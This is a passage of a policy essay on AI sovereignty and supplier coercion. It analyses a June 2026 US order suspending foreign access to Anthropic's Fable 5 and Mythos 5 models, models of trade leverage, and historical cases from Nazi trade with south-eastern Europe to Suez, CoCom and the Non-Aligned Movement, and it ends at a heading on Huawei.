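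*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with oil in the twentieth-century Middle East. American and European companies signed concession agreements that gave them exclusive rights to oil-producing land, so local states kept formal sovereignty while foreign companies controlled the oil. Technology companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds, data centres and models, and Yew and colleagues worry that the sellers will decide what "sovereign" means. A government might want to keep foreign authorities out of its records, but the seller may be offering only servers inside the country. As Liu notes, an American law, the CLOUD Act, can reach data on American-owned servers abroad.

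Yew and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies present themselves as bringing a resource to the host country, whereas oil companies came for one it already had. But they argue that the sale can hide extraction from the host country, especially of data. They recommend measuring how much technology the seller transfers and tracing where the data goes. For a new national data centre, that could mean asking whether local engineers could run it without the vendor.

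The history of oil also offers some support for acting together. After Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, foreign companies boycotted it, and the American and British governments helped overthrow its prime minister in 1953. Producers had much more success in the 1970s, when many of them took control of their oil and coordinated production. But a government that seized an oilfield still had the oil, whereas one that seized an American data centre would have ageing chips and models that no longer received updates. Countries with minerals are closer to the position of the oil states, although they also need refineries.

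Observatorio Global UDLAP's *The AI cold war needs a nonaligned movement* summarises a proposal by García-Herrero and Dutta for a digital version of the Non-Aligned Movement, the Cold War group of states that stayed out of the military blocs. Governments would map which foreign providers run their hospitals and banks, coordinate on shared technical risks and demand a real transfer of skills. They would aim to set terms for foreign AI, which is more practical than refusing it. Low-income countries have less than 0.1 percent of the world's rentable data centre capacity, according to World Bank figures in The Express Tribune, so many could not run much AI of their own.

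Withholding data has drawbacks too, because models tend to work badly in languages that are scarce in their training data. Local control may work better than withholding. Yew and colleagues point to SEA-LION, a Singaporean government model that reportedly outperforms leading corporate models in Indonesian languages.

State control of data can also be unjust, since a government with authority over its citizens' data can use that data to watch them. Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted a different kind of data sovereignty since 1998, through principles of ownership, control, access and possession. They claim these rights for their own communities, against the federal government as well as companies. A non-aligned movement of governments would not automatically protect these rights, and some members might oppose them.

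## Can a supplier country turn access into obedience?

A government deciding whether to join a bloc has to judge how much its supplier could make it do. Economists have studied this problem since the 1940s, but for AI it was mostly theoretical until June 2026, when the United States ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models.

### How dependence becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman had Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in mind when he wrote the classic account of how trade gives one country influence over another, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both countries gain from trade, but one may find it much harder to replace the other. The less dependent country then has influence and may never need to make a threat, because its partner has to consider what would happen if the trade stopped.

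Hirschman also proposed a measure of how far a country's trade depends on a few partners, now called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. In its usual form, it adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares. A country that buys 90 percent of its chips from one supplier and 10 percent from another scores 0.82, and one that buys equally from four suppliers scores 0.25. The lower score would be misleading if all four suppliers needed an American export licence, because one government could then stop all of them.

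In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two ways a government can use its control of a network's hub. It can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were financial messaging and the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that frontier AI fits the same pattern, and that its hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them.

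The panopticon effect has received less attention in AI, but a company that runs a model for a foreign ministry could technically see what the ministry asks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. This is a sensible precaution, and there is no sign that American officials have used the data to spy on allies. A ministry might still prefer to keep its most sensitive questions on its own machines.

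Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a formal model. A dominant country, which they call the hegemon, threatens to withhold something unless a foreign government or company does what it wants. The demand might be for money, for restrictions on trade with a third country, or for a political concession. The target then compares two outcomes. If it complies, it keeps its access but bears the cost of the demand. If it refuses, it falls back on its outside option, which is the best it can do without the supplier after the cost of switching. It therefore complies only while

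*value of access − cost of the demand > outside option.*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that access to American AI is worth 100 to a country, the best alternative is worth 92, and switching would cost 5. The country's outside option is then worth 87, so the supplier can demand concessions worth up to 13. If the alternative is worth only 60, the outside option falls to 55 and the supplier can demand up to 45, more than three times as much, even though the value of American AI has not changed.

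The limit also affects what kind of obedience a supplier can get. Stricter customs checks on chips might cost the country 5, and removing a Chinese company from its telephone network might cost 30. If the limit is 13, the country would agree to the checks but keep the Chinese company. So a supplier might get small changes in technology policy from many countries without being able to direct the foreign policy of any.

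The hegemon can sometimes get more by pressuring companies than by pressuring their government. In another 2026 paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger observe that a demand may cost a company much less than it is worth to the hegemon. A bank that drops a Chinese software supplier, for example, counts its own expenses but not the effect on its country's relations with China. If enough banks do the same, the country moves closer to the United States without its government deciding to. Pressuring the government loses some of this advantage but can reach companies that the hegemon has no direct hold over.

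### Why repeated demands push countries to leave

A country usually bears the cost of switching once, but it may face a new demand every year. Suppose the supplier in the first example demands 10 a year, which is below its limit of 13. The table shows the country's total benefit if it stays and meets the demand each year, and if it leaves at the start.

| Years ahead that the country considers | Stay and pay 10 a year | Leave at the start |
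|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 87 |
| 2 | 180 | 179 |
| 3 | 270 | 271 |

A government that looks only one or two years ahead will stay with its supplier, but over three years leaving is better. In the long run the supplier can demand little more than 8 a year, the difference between its product and the alternative.

The country can also spend money to improve the alternative. If the alternative is worth 60, the supplier can demand up to 45. Suppose a national project costing 40 would raise the alternative's value to 80. The supplier could then demand at most 25, and if it had been demanding as much as it could, the project would pay for itself in two years. The country would benefit from being able to use the new system even if it never did.

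Clayton and colleagues call such measures anti-coercion policies. In the simplest version of their model, which concerns financial services, every country cuts itself off from the hegemon's system and relies on its own. They all end up worse off than they would be with neither the coercion nor the defences. This is because a shared payment system becomes more useful as more banks join, and each government that leaves ignores the loss to those that remain.

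This loss may be smaller for AI models, since an additional user takes up scarce chips and may not improve the service for others. It is probably larger for software such as Nvidia's CUDA, where each new developer adds to the code that everyone can use.

The model also shows why a small amount of diversification can matter a great deal. Clayton and colleagues find that power rises steeply as a hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. In the standard kind of production function they use, suppose a supplier with a share *s* of spending on an input withdraws and other prices stay the same. The cost of the input then rises by a factor of

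*(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (e − 1)),*

where *e* measures how easily buyers can substitute one source for another. If *e* is 5, a value chosen only for illustration, losing a supplier with a 95 percent share raises the cost by 111 percent, and losing one with an 85 percent share raises it by 61 percent. A reduction from 50 to 40 percent makes much less difference, lowering the increase from 19 to 14 percent. A country that gets nearly everything from one source therefore gains most from its first purchases elsewhere, provided that "elsewhere" means another government's jurisdiction.

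By their estimates, most Chinese power comes from manufacturing, while American power relies heavily on financial services. The United States and its partners often provide more than 80 or 90 percent of the financial services that a target country uses. These figures come from trade and production data, which probably capture little of countries' recent dependence on AI.

A hegemon that understands this has a reason to restrain itself. If it can commit convincingly to making fewer demands, other countries will invest less in alternatives, and it will keep more of its power. But such a promise is hard to make convincing. Woodward and Rogoyski point to satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, because the United States, though an ally, could have denied it GPS in a crisis.

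### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations looking for flaws in important software.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

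The government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and worried that people could use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other companies' public models could do the same things. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's later tests confirmed this, although it also trained a new safeguard to block the method.

The legal basis was unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously told companies that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, but the regulation it relied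 on concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. More than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American, regained access to Mythos, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), but Fable remained off the market.

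The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government on restoring it to others, including partners abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

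### What allied governments did

On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get Mythos. The June order cut ENISA off along with everyone else. The European Commission objected that export controls should not be discriminatory, according to Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). It then had to take the matter up with the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes, because Anthropic could no longer decide who got access.

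Britain may have asked for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report that a source close to Trump saw "zero chance" of one. That account depends on a single anonymous source. On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another speaker defended the Americans, saying they had acted urgently on a security flaw and had no hidden agenda.

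The leaders of the G7 met in France that week. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" about the unequal treatment. Newsday (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American companies could lose value if they kept switching off access, and promised more money for French AI. Mark Carney compared the shutdown with the 2008 financial crisis, because so many organisations depended on a single provider.

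The leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" in allied countries access to advanced models. Macron said they had agreed to work towards a platform where democracies would set common standards and share information about security, and that ministers would meet in September (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). None of the nine joint statements he listed was about frontier models, so this agreement was looser than those on subjects such as critical minerals and migrant smuggling.

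These reactions only partly fit the theory. Woodward and Rogoyski interpret them as the search for other suppliers that coercion usually provokes. Politicians from rival parties in France and the Netherlands called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). But building an alternative takes years, and in the meantime the same governments were asking Washington to restore their access. A "trusted partners" scheme could increase American leverage, since Washington would presumably help decide who was trusted. Countries might then change their security rules to qualify.

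### Coercion or a domestic safety measure

To coerce a foreign government, a supplier country has to tell that government what to do. No American demand to a foreign government over the June order has become public. Britain and France could not have ended the shutdown by changing a law or removing a Chinese supplier. Anthropic was the only party that could end it, and it accepted conditions before the US government relented. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* therefore treats the episode as part of Washington's use of economic coercion at home.

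The motive for the order is less clear. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some experts suspected punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on one company or extreme concern for national security.

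The focus on nationality looks discriminatory, especially since the exemptions of 26 June left out foreign organisations that had been using Mythos for defence. A British bank is not obviously a greater risk than an American one. But American export law probably explains much of this focus. Export controls apply to foreign countries and foreign people, so the Commerce Department could act quickly against foreigners but had no similar power to recall a model from Americans. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that without broader safety rules, the department may have had no option except one-off private orders.

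The order is therefore best read as a domestic measure with serious effects abroad. This should reassure allies about American intentions, but not about their supply. Such a measure may even be harder to guard against than coercion, because a coerced country can at least choose to comply.

The order may also have made American access less valuable. Suppose the country in the first invented example now sees a one-in-ten chance each year of a shutdown that would cut the value of access from 100 to 50. Access would then be worth 95 on average instead of 100, so the largest demand the country would accept would fall from 13 to 8. Washington would have lost over a third of its leverage without making any demand. The actual loss was probably smaller, since this shutdown lasted less than three weeks and older models kept working.

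Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that barring allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and cooperation that a global crisis would require, and does not make the United States any better prepared for one.

### The rule with three tiers

An American rule from the previous year came much closer to offering access in return for alignment. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips, denied almost all access to countries under an American arms embargo, and limited how much computing power all other countries could import. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time, covering those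 trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

A government in the middle group could double its chip limit by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. In terms of the model, Washington had stated in advance what it wanted and what it would give in return. A country that needed few chips could ignore the offer, but one that planned large data centres would have had to consider it seriously.

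The rule also drew complaints from several allies placed in its middle group, which included Poland, a NATO member. In May 2025, before the rule's main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation. The administration issued no replacement, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the terms. Large buyers such as the Gulf states then negotiated individually.

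Under the Diffusion Rule, Britain was among the 18 favoured countries and could read the conditions in a published document. The June 2026 order, by contrast, treated British and Russian citizens alike, and the government never published it. An ally that had aligned its policies to reach the top group would have gained nothing from doing so when the order came.

### The suspended deal with Britain

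The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025 to cooperate on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. Washington later suspended it, reportedly over British food standards. Unlike the June order, the suspension involved a demand on a foreign government, and Britain could have met it.

The threat was weak, though, because the deal offered cooperation, not access. British companies could still buy Nvidia's chips and subscribe to American models, while changing the food standards would have angered farmers and many consumers. Britain did not give way quickly, as the model predicts when a supplier withholds something of modest value and asks for a politically difficult concession.

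American companies also kept doing business in Britain. In April 2026, four months after the suspension, Anthropic was preparing to give British banks access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Threatening that access would have given Washington much more leverage, but it would also have hurt an American company and given Britain a stronger reason to look for other suppliers.

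### China's rare-earth controls

China's best source of leverage is minerals. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers in several countries soon stopped some production because they could not get magnets in time. In October China announced much broader rules, which would have covered products made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese material. They resembled the American controls on foreign chips made with American technology.

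The pressure had some effect, because factories had few other sources of these materials and could not wait years for new refineries. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, China suspended its October rules for a year. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted Chinese firms, and it lowered some tariffs. Beijing had thus helped to change American technology policy, whereas Washington had not managed to change Britain's by suspending their deal.

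The result was still a truce, not obedience. Each government gave up something it had recently threatened to do, but the United States kept its main controls on advanced chips and China kept the April licence requirement. A smaller country with less to threaten in return might have had to concede more, or it might have suffered from the shortage without being asked to concede anything, as many European manufacturers did.

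The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi were to meet again in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether Beijing extended it, let the rules return or replaced them. Even if China renewed the suspension, it could let it lapse the next time the two governments quarrelled. A factory manager deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract with a more expensive Australian supplier would have to consider that risk.

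Other countries have begun to pay for alternatives. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders agreed on 195 critical-minerals projects worth €64 billion, by Macron's count. China's share of rare earths is so high that even a modest increase in supply from elsewhere should reduce its leverage considerably. But refineries take years to build, so China can probably use that leverage several more times before it weakens.

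### Early access to restricted models

Companies also decide which countries get access first, often before any government tells them to. In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Mythos to a mainly American group of about 50 members through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. British banks got access next, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait until June.

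On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the selection as based on risk. Most maintained software or infrastructure where, by Anthropic's estimate, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet the company's security requirements. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that gained access.

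Anthropic did not ask any of these countries for political support. Its criteria still favour large, rich countries, which have more of the important software vendors and more companies that can keep a dangerous model secure. A power company in a small African country might be just as vulnerable, but an attack on it would affect fewer people. Such countries benefit indirectly, because Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. The power company would still have to find the flaws in its own custom systems without Mythos.

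The company's choices are also hard to separate from its government's. Anthropic consulted American officials before the June expansion, and after the cut-off it was coordinating with them on which foreign partners could return. In June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order. RUSI complains that outsiders cannot see who sets these tiers or by what criteria, and that those left out cannot appeal.

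Britain's AI Security Institute was one of the few organisations that tested both Fable and Mythos before release, because developers value its expertise. This testing gave British officials early warning of the models' abilities and time to advise companies on their defences, but it did not keep the models running in Britain after 12 June.

The influence gained from early access may also be short-lived. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months of June 2026. A government using early access to change another country's policy would have to make its demand before then or have a newer model to withhold.

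## Did earlier dependence produce alignment?

Advanced AI is too new for anyone to know how governments will respond to years of demands from a supplier. But great powers have controlled other things that weaker states needed, including export markets, currency support, nuclear protection and satellite signals. Some of those states changed their foreign policy within weeks. Others built their own alternative, found another supplier or refused to comply.

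### German trade with south-eastern Europe

During the Depression the countries of south-eastern Europe struggled to sell their grain, livestock and tobacco. Nazi Germany bought them, mostly under agreements from 1934 onwards that avoided foreign currency. A German importer of Bulgarian tobacco paid marks into a blocked account, and Bulgaria could spend them only on German goods. Asenova (2007), in *German-Bulgarian Relations in the Inter-war Period*, calls the result monetary dependence, because each sale to Germany committed Bulgaria to a purchase there. By 1938 Germany took 59 percent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 percent of its imports, while Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 percent of German trade.

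Germany wanted food, oil and metals for rearmament, and it wanted its suppliers to move away from France and Britain. It had some success. Gross (2010), in *Imperial Institutions*, describes how Yugoslavia's prime minister, Milan Stojadinović, blocked limits on German trade and kept the country neutral in 1937 and 1938, although France tried to draw it into French security arrangements. A Romanian minister told a German diplomat that Romania was moving closer to Germany "not out of love for Germany, rather out of love for Romania". The shift toward Germany took three or four years from the first agreements.

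Neutrality fell far short of obedience. German negotiators could not get either country to sign a binding diplomatic commitment, and Gross finds that they could not dictate economic terms until an agreement with Romania in March 1939. By then Germany had annexed Austria and broken up Czechoslovakia. Even the most dependent countries kept some freedom in trade. WIFO's *Deutschlands Handel mit den Südostländern* (1939), a report from an economic institute in Nazi-ruled Vienna, complained that these countries sent their most marketable minerals, such as Yugoslav copper, to buyers who paid in hard currency.

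WIFO's figures also allow each country's dependence to be compared with what it did in the Second World War. The institute counted Austria and the former Czechoslovakia and Poland together with Germany, so its shares are higher than those for Germany alone.

| Country | Exports going to the German area, 1938 | Position by April 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 69% | Joined the Axis in March 1941 |
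| Hungary | 51% | Joined the Axis in November 1940 |
| Yugoslavia | 51% | Joined in March 1941; officers overthrew the government two days later, and Germany invaded |
| Turkey | 49% | Neutral, with a treaty with Britain and France |
| Greece | 45% | At war with Italy and Germany |
| Romania | 37% | Joined the Axis in November 1940 |

Romania sent the smallest share of its exports to the German area but later sent the largest of these armies to fight the Soviet Union. Turkey sent half its exports there and stayed out of the war until 1945. Military danger explains these choices better than trade does. In 1940 France, Romania's old protector, surrendered to Germany, and the Soviet Union seized Romanian territory. Bulgaria joined the Axis when German troops were about to cross the Danube.

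Germany may not have created much of south-eastern Europe's dependence on it. *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small* (Ritschl, 2001) used secret German foreign exchange records and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect from 1938 to 1940. The region had come to rely on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the adjusted regional trade pattern looked much as it had in 1913.

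The comparison with AI is imperfect because German power came largely from buying other countries' goods. A government that offended Berlin risked ruining its own farmers, who were most of the population. American AI companies mainly sell, and losing a service is different from losing a market. The supply-chain side of Pax Silica is a closer parallel, because American companies are the main final customers there. Gross also describes how German trade fairs, chambers of commerce and student exchanges created a group of local businesspeople and politicians with a stake in German trade. Engineers who have spent their careers using one country's AI tools might similarly lobby for that country.

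### The Suez crisis

Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956, three months after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the attack and had unusual leverage over Britain because Britain was spending its dollar reserves to keep the pound at $2.80. According to *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001), British officials thought markets would expect a devaluation if reserves fell below $2 billion, and the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, would have to announce on 4 December that they had. Britain could not get a large enough loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) without American support.

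Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, but Washington also wanted British troops out of Egypt. In a telegram of 22 November, Macmillan (1956), in *Suez and the United States*, warned the US treasury secretary, George Humphrey, that an economic disaster would be "a major victory for the communists". Humphrey replied that help would come once Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". On 3 December the British government announced that it would withdraw its troops. Humphrey then proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF at once and have another $739 million on standby.

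Five weeks passed between the Israeli invasion and the British retreat. The episode is probably the clearest case of a great power using an ally's dependence to reverse a major foreign policy of that ally. Britain also faced Soviet threats and a hostile vote at the United Nations, so money was not the only pressure, but the timing of the withdrawal closely fits the reserve deadline.

Britain did not always do what the United States wanted afterwards. In the mid-1960s, Britain again needed American support for the pound, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted British soldiers in Vietnam. Prime Minister Harold Wilson offered diplomatic backing but sent no troops. The United States also wanted to keep the pound from collapsing, which limited what it could threaten.

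An AI supplier could cut off access as quickly as Humphrey acted in 1956, and restore it just as quickly once the customer complied. But losing a frontier model today would do much less damage than a collapse of the pound would have done then.

### The American nuclear guarantee

During the Cold War the United States promised to defend allies that could not have defended themselves against the Soviet Union, China or North Korea. In return it expected them to go without nuclear weapons, a large concession for a state that feared invasion.

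South Korea tested this bargain in the 1970s. After the United States withdrew a division from the country in 1971, President Park Chung Hee doubted that the remaining American troops would stay. In late 1974 he authorised work on nuclear weapons technology, and his government negotiated with France for a plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to a report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Park had told journalists that he wanted bombs by 1977 (National Security Archive, 2017). American intelligence originally thought that South Korea could produce a nuclear device by 1980.

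Washington began with commercial pressure. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* described a plan to warn Seoul that the French plant could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, including a loan for South Korea's second American-built power reactor. The South Koreans resisted, and American officials suspected this was partly a bluff. Another document held by the National Security Archive went further, linking the plant to domestic American support for the whole security relationship.

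South Korea ended its talks with France in January 1976 and suspended its nuclear weapons programme that December, according to Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. The United States needed help to achieve this. In a document held by the National Security Archive, American officials acknowledged that other sources of nuclear technology reduced their leverage. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* describes how the Canadian and French governments worked with the United States to cut off those sources.

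West Germany took longer to give way. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy studied its pursuit of the bomb from 1954 until 1969, when it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that promising to protect an ally may not be enough to restrain it, and that the protector may also have to threaten to leave. American troops in West Germany also gave Washington influence over monetary policy. In 1967, during negotiations over the cost of those troops, the West German central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for American gold.

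France faced the same Soviet threat but tested its own nuclear bomb in 1960 and left NATO's integrated command in 1966. Badalassi and Gloriant call the idea that the bomb had fully restored French independence "partially illusory", and France remained in the alliance. But it could disagree with Washington more openly than West Germany, which had renounced producing nuclear weapons and had Soviet troops on its border.

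A frontier model does not protect a country from invasion, so on its own it gives the supplier much less power than a nuclear guarantee. But their effects are hard to separate, because the United States supplies both to many of the same countries. A Polish or South Korean minister weighing an American request about AI would probably consider the country's reliance on American soldiers as well as on American chips.

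### Cut-offs that led to independence

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs in the United States, and the two countries promised in wartime agreements to keep cooperating. Congress ended most of this cooperation with the McMahon Act of August 1946, which restricted sharing nuclear information with any foreign country. Legislators were trying to protect a dangerous technology and made no exception for Britain, their closest ally. In this respect the act resembled the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

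In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 the US Congress changed the law, and the two countries resumed nuclear cooperation. Britain had regained access to American help by showing that it could manage alone, but it soon became dependent again. Since the 1960s its nuclear submarines have carried American-designed missiles.

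China's break with the Soviet Union was more hostile. In 1957 Moscow promised China a sample atomic bomb and technical data, and it supplied equipment for enriching uranium. In 1958 it proposed a joint submarine fleet and a jointly owned military radio station in China, which Mao Zedong regarded as attempts at control. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withheld the sample bomb in 1959, then withdrew about 1,400 experts from projects across China in the summer of 1960. China tested its own bomb in October 1964.

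The withdrawal badly damaged the Chinese economy, which was already suffering from famine, but it did not bring China back into alignment with the Soviet Union. The quarrel became public, and the two armies fought on their border in 1969. Khrushchev had cut off help after Chinese scientists had learned much of what they needed, and he had used up most of his leverage in a single summer.

Both countries had a fixed goal, because a basic atomic bomb deterred attackers in 1964 even though the superpowers had far better ones. An AI project for processing tax returns also has a fixed goal, but one for cyber defence does not. Most AI programmes also need a constant supply of foreign parts, which neither bomb programme did.

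Europe and China built alternatives to GPS because the United States could have cut off their access in a crisis, although it never did so for most users. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States also deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

Washington lobbied against Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because its signals might interfere with American military ones. EU ministers approved it in 2002 anyway. Two years later, the EU agreed to change the planned signals so that American forces could jam Galileo in a war without jamming their own. Europe conceded this military point while it continued to build its alternative to GPS. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China's BeiDou, which dates from 1994, reached worldwide coverage in 2020.

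People in Europe and China still use GPS. Most new phones combine signals from several systems, so Galileo and BeiDou are backups as much as replacements. Governments could treat a national AI model the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances are even less credible for AI than for GPS, because private companies own the models and have legal duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their own government. But GPS was free and improved slowly, which gave Europe 14 years to build a substitute at little risk. A national AI project could fall further behind in that time.

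### Embargoes among allies

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which most NATO members and Japan eventually joined, restricted sales of sensitive technology to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. It is the nearest historical equivalent to a technology bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and any member could veto a change. The United States gave the other members aid and protection, and wanted them to give up profitable sales. Under a 1951 American law, countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc risked losing American aid, although presidents regularly granted exceptions.

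CoCom members broadly followed the rules on the most sensitive goods for more than 40 years, but they did not always accept American preferences. Britain and others wanted a shorter list of controlled goods. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter controls that CoCom applied to China, and other governments soon did the same. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. Japan tightened its law after the sale became public in 1987.

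Such controls work better when there are fewer suppliers. Many companies could make machine tools, but only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so a government can supervise their sale much more easily. Software is harder to control. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code, and that Washington had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Open-weight models spread similarly, although their users still need chips to run them.

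The sharpest dispute within the Western alliance concerned a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that used American designs under licence. Modern American controls apply the same principle to foreign chips made with American technology.

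Britain, France, Italy and West Germany rejected the demand. Even Margaret Thatcher, perhaps Reagan's closest ally, told British companies to honour their contracts. The Europeans pointed out that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union, much as allies can now point to Nvidia's sales to China. The United States penalised several of the companies, then lifted the sanctions in November in return for a promise to study trade controls together. Soviet gas reached Western Europe through the pipeline in 1984.

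All four governments depended on American protection, but the guarantee that restrained West Germany's nuclear ambitions did not make it comply on gas. By complying, the four would have lost jobs and fuel, and Washington could hardly withdraw its army over a pipeline. They also refused together, and their companies already had many of the American parts and designs. A European cloud company could not hold out for long, because it would need new American chips to expand.

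### Yugoslavia and the Non-Aligned Movement

In 1948 about half of Yugoslavia's trade was with the Soviet bloc, and its army used Soviet weapons and advisers. Joseph Stalin wanted Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, to submit his foreign and economic policy to Moscow. When Tito refused, Stalin expelled the Yugoslav party from the bloc's political organisation, and by 1950 trade between Yugoslavia and the bloc had almost stopped.

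Yugoslavia survived because the United States offered a substitute for Soviet support. American loans began in 1949 and weapons followed in 1951. Tito closed the border to communist fighters in Greece, which pleased Washington, but he remained a communist and never joined NATO. The Americans asked for little because a communist state outside Moscow's control was already useful to them. Yugoslavia also had its own army and no Soviet garrison. Hungary, which did have Soviet troops, tried to leave the bloc in 1956, and the Soviet army crushed the attempt within days.

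In 1961 Tito hosted the first summit of what became the Non-Aligned Movement, attended by 25 countries. Its members supported decolonisation, but the movement could supply little, so each country still had to find its own weapons, loans and machinery. Many got them from both superpowers by letting each worry that the other would offer more.

Dependence affected what some members said in public. India bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and signed a friendship treaty with it in 1971. In January 1980, India abstained when the UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave Afghanistan. But it did not join the Soviet alliance or give Moscow bases. Egypt relied on Soviet weapons even more heavily, yet President Anwar Sadat expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers in 1972 and later moved Egypt to the American side.

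During the Cold War, these countries had two patrons that could each supply modern weapons in quantity. China cannot yet match the United States as a supplier of AI chips, so a new non-aligned movement would probably find it harder to play the two powers against each other.

### The campaign against Huawei

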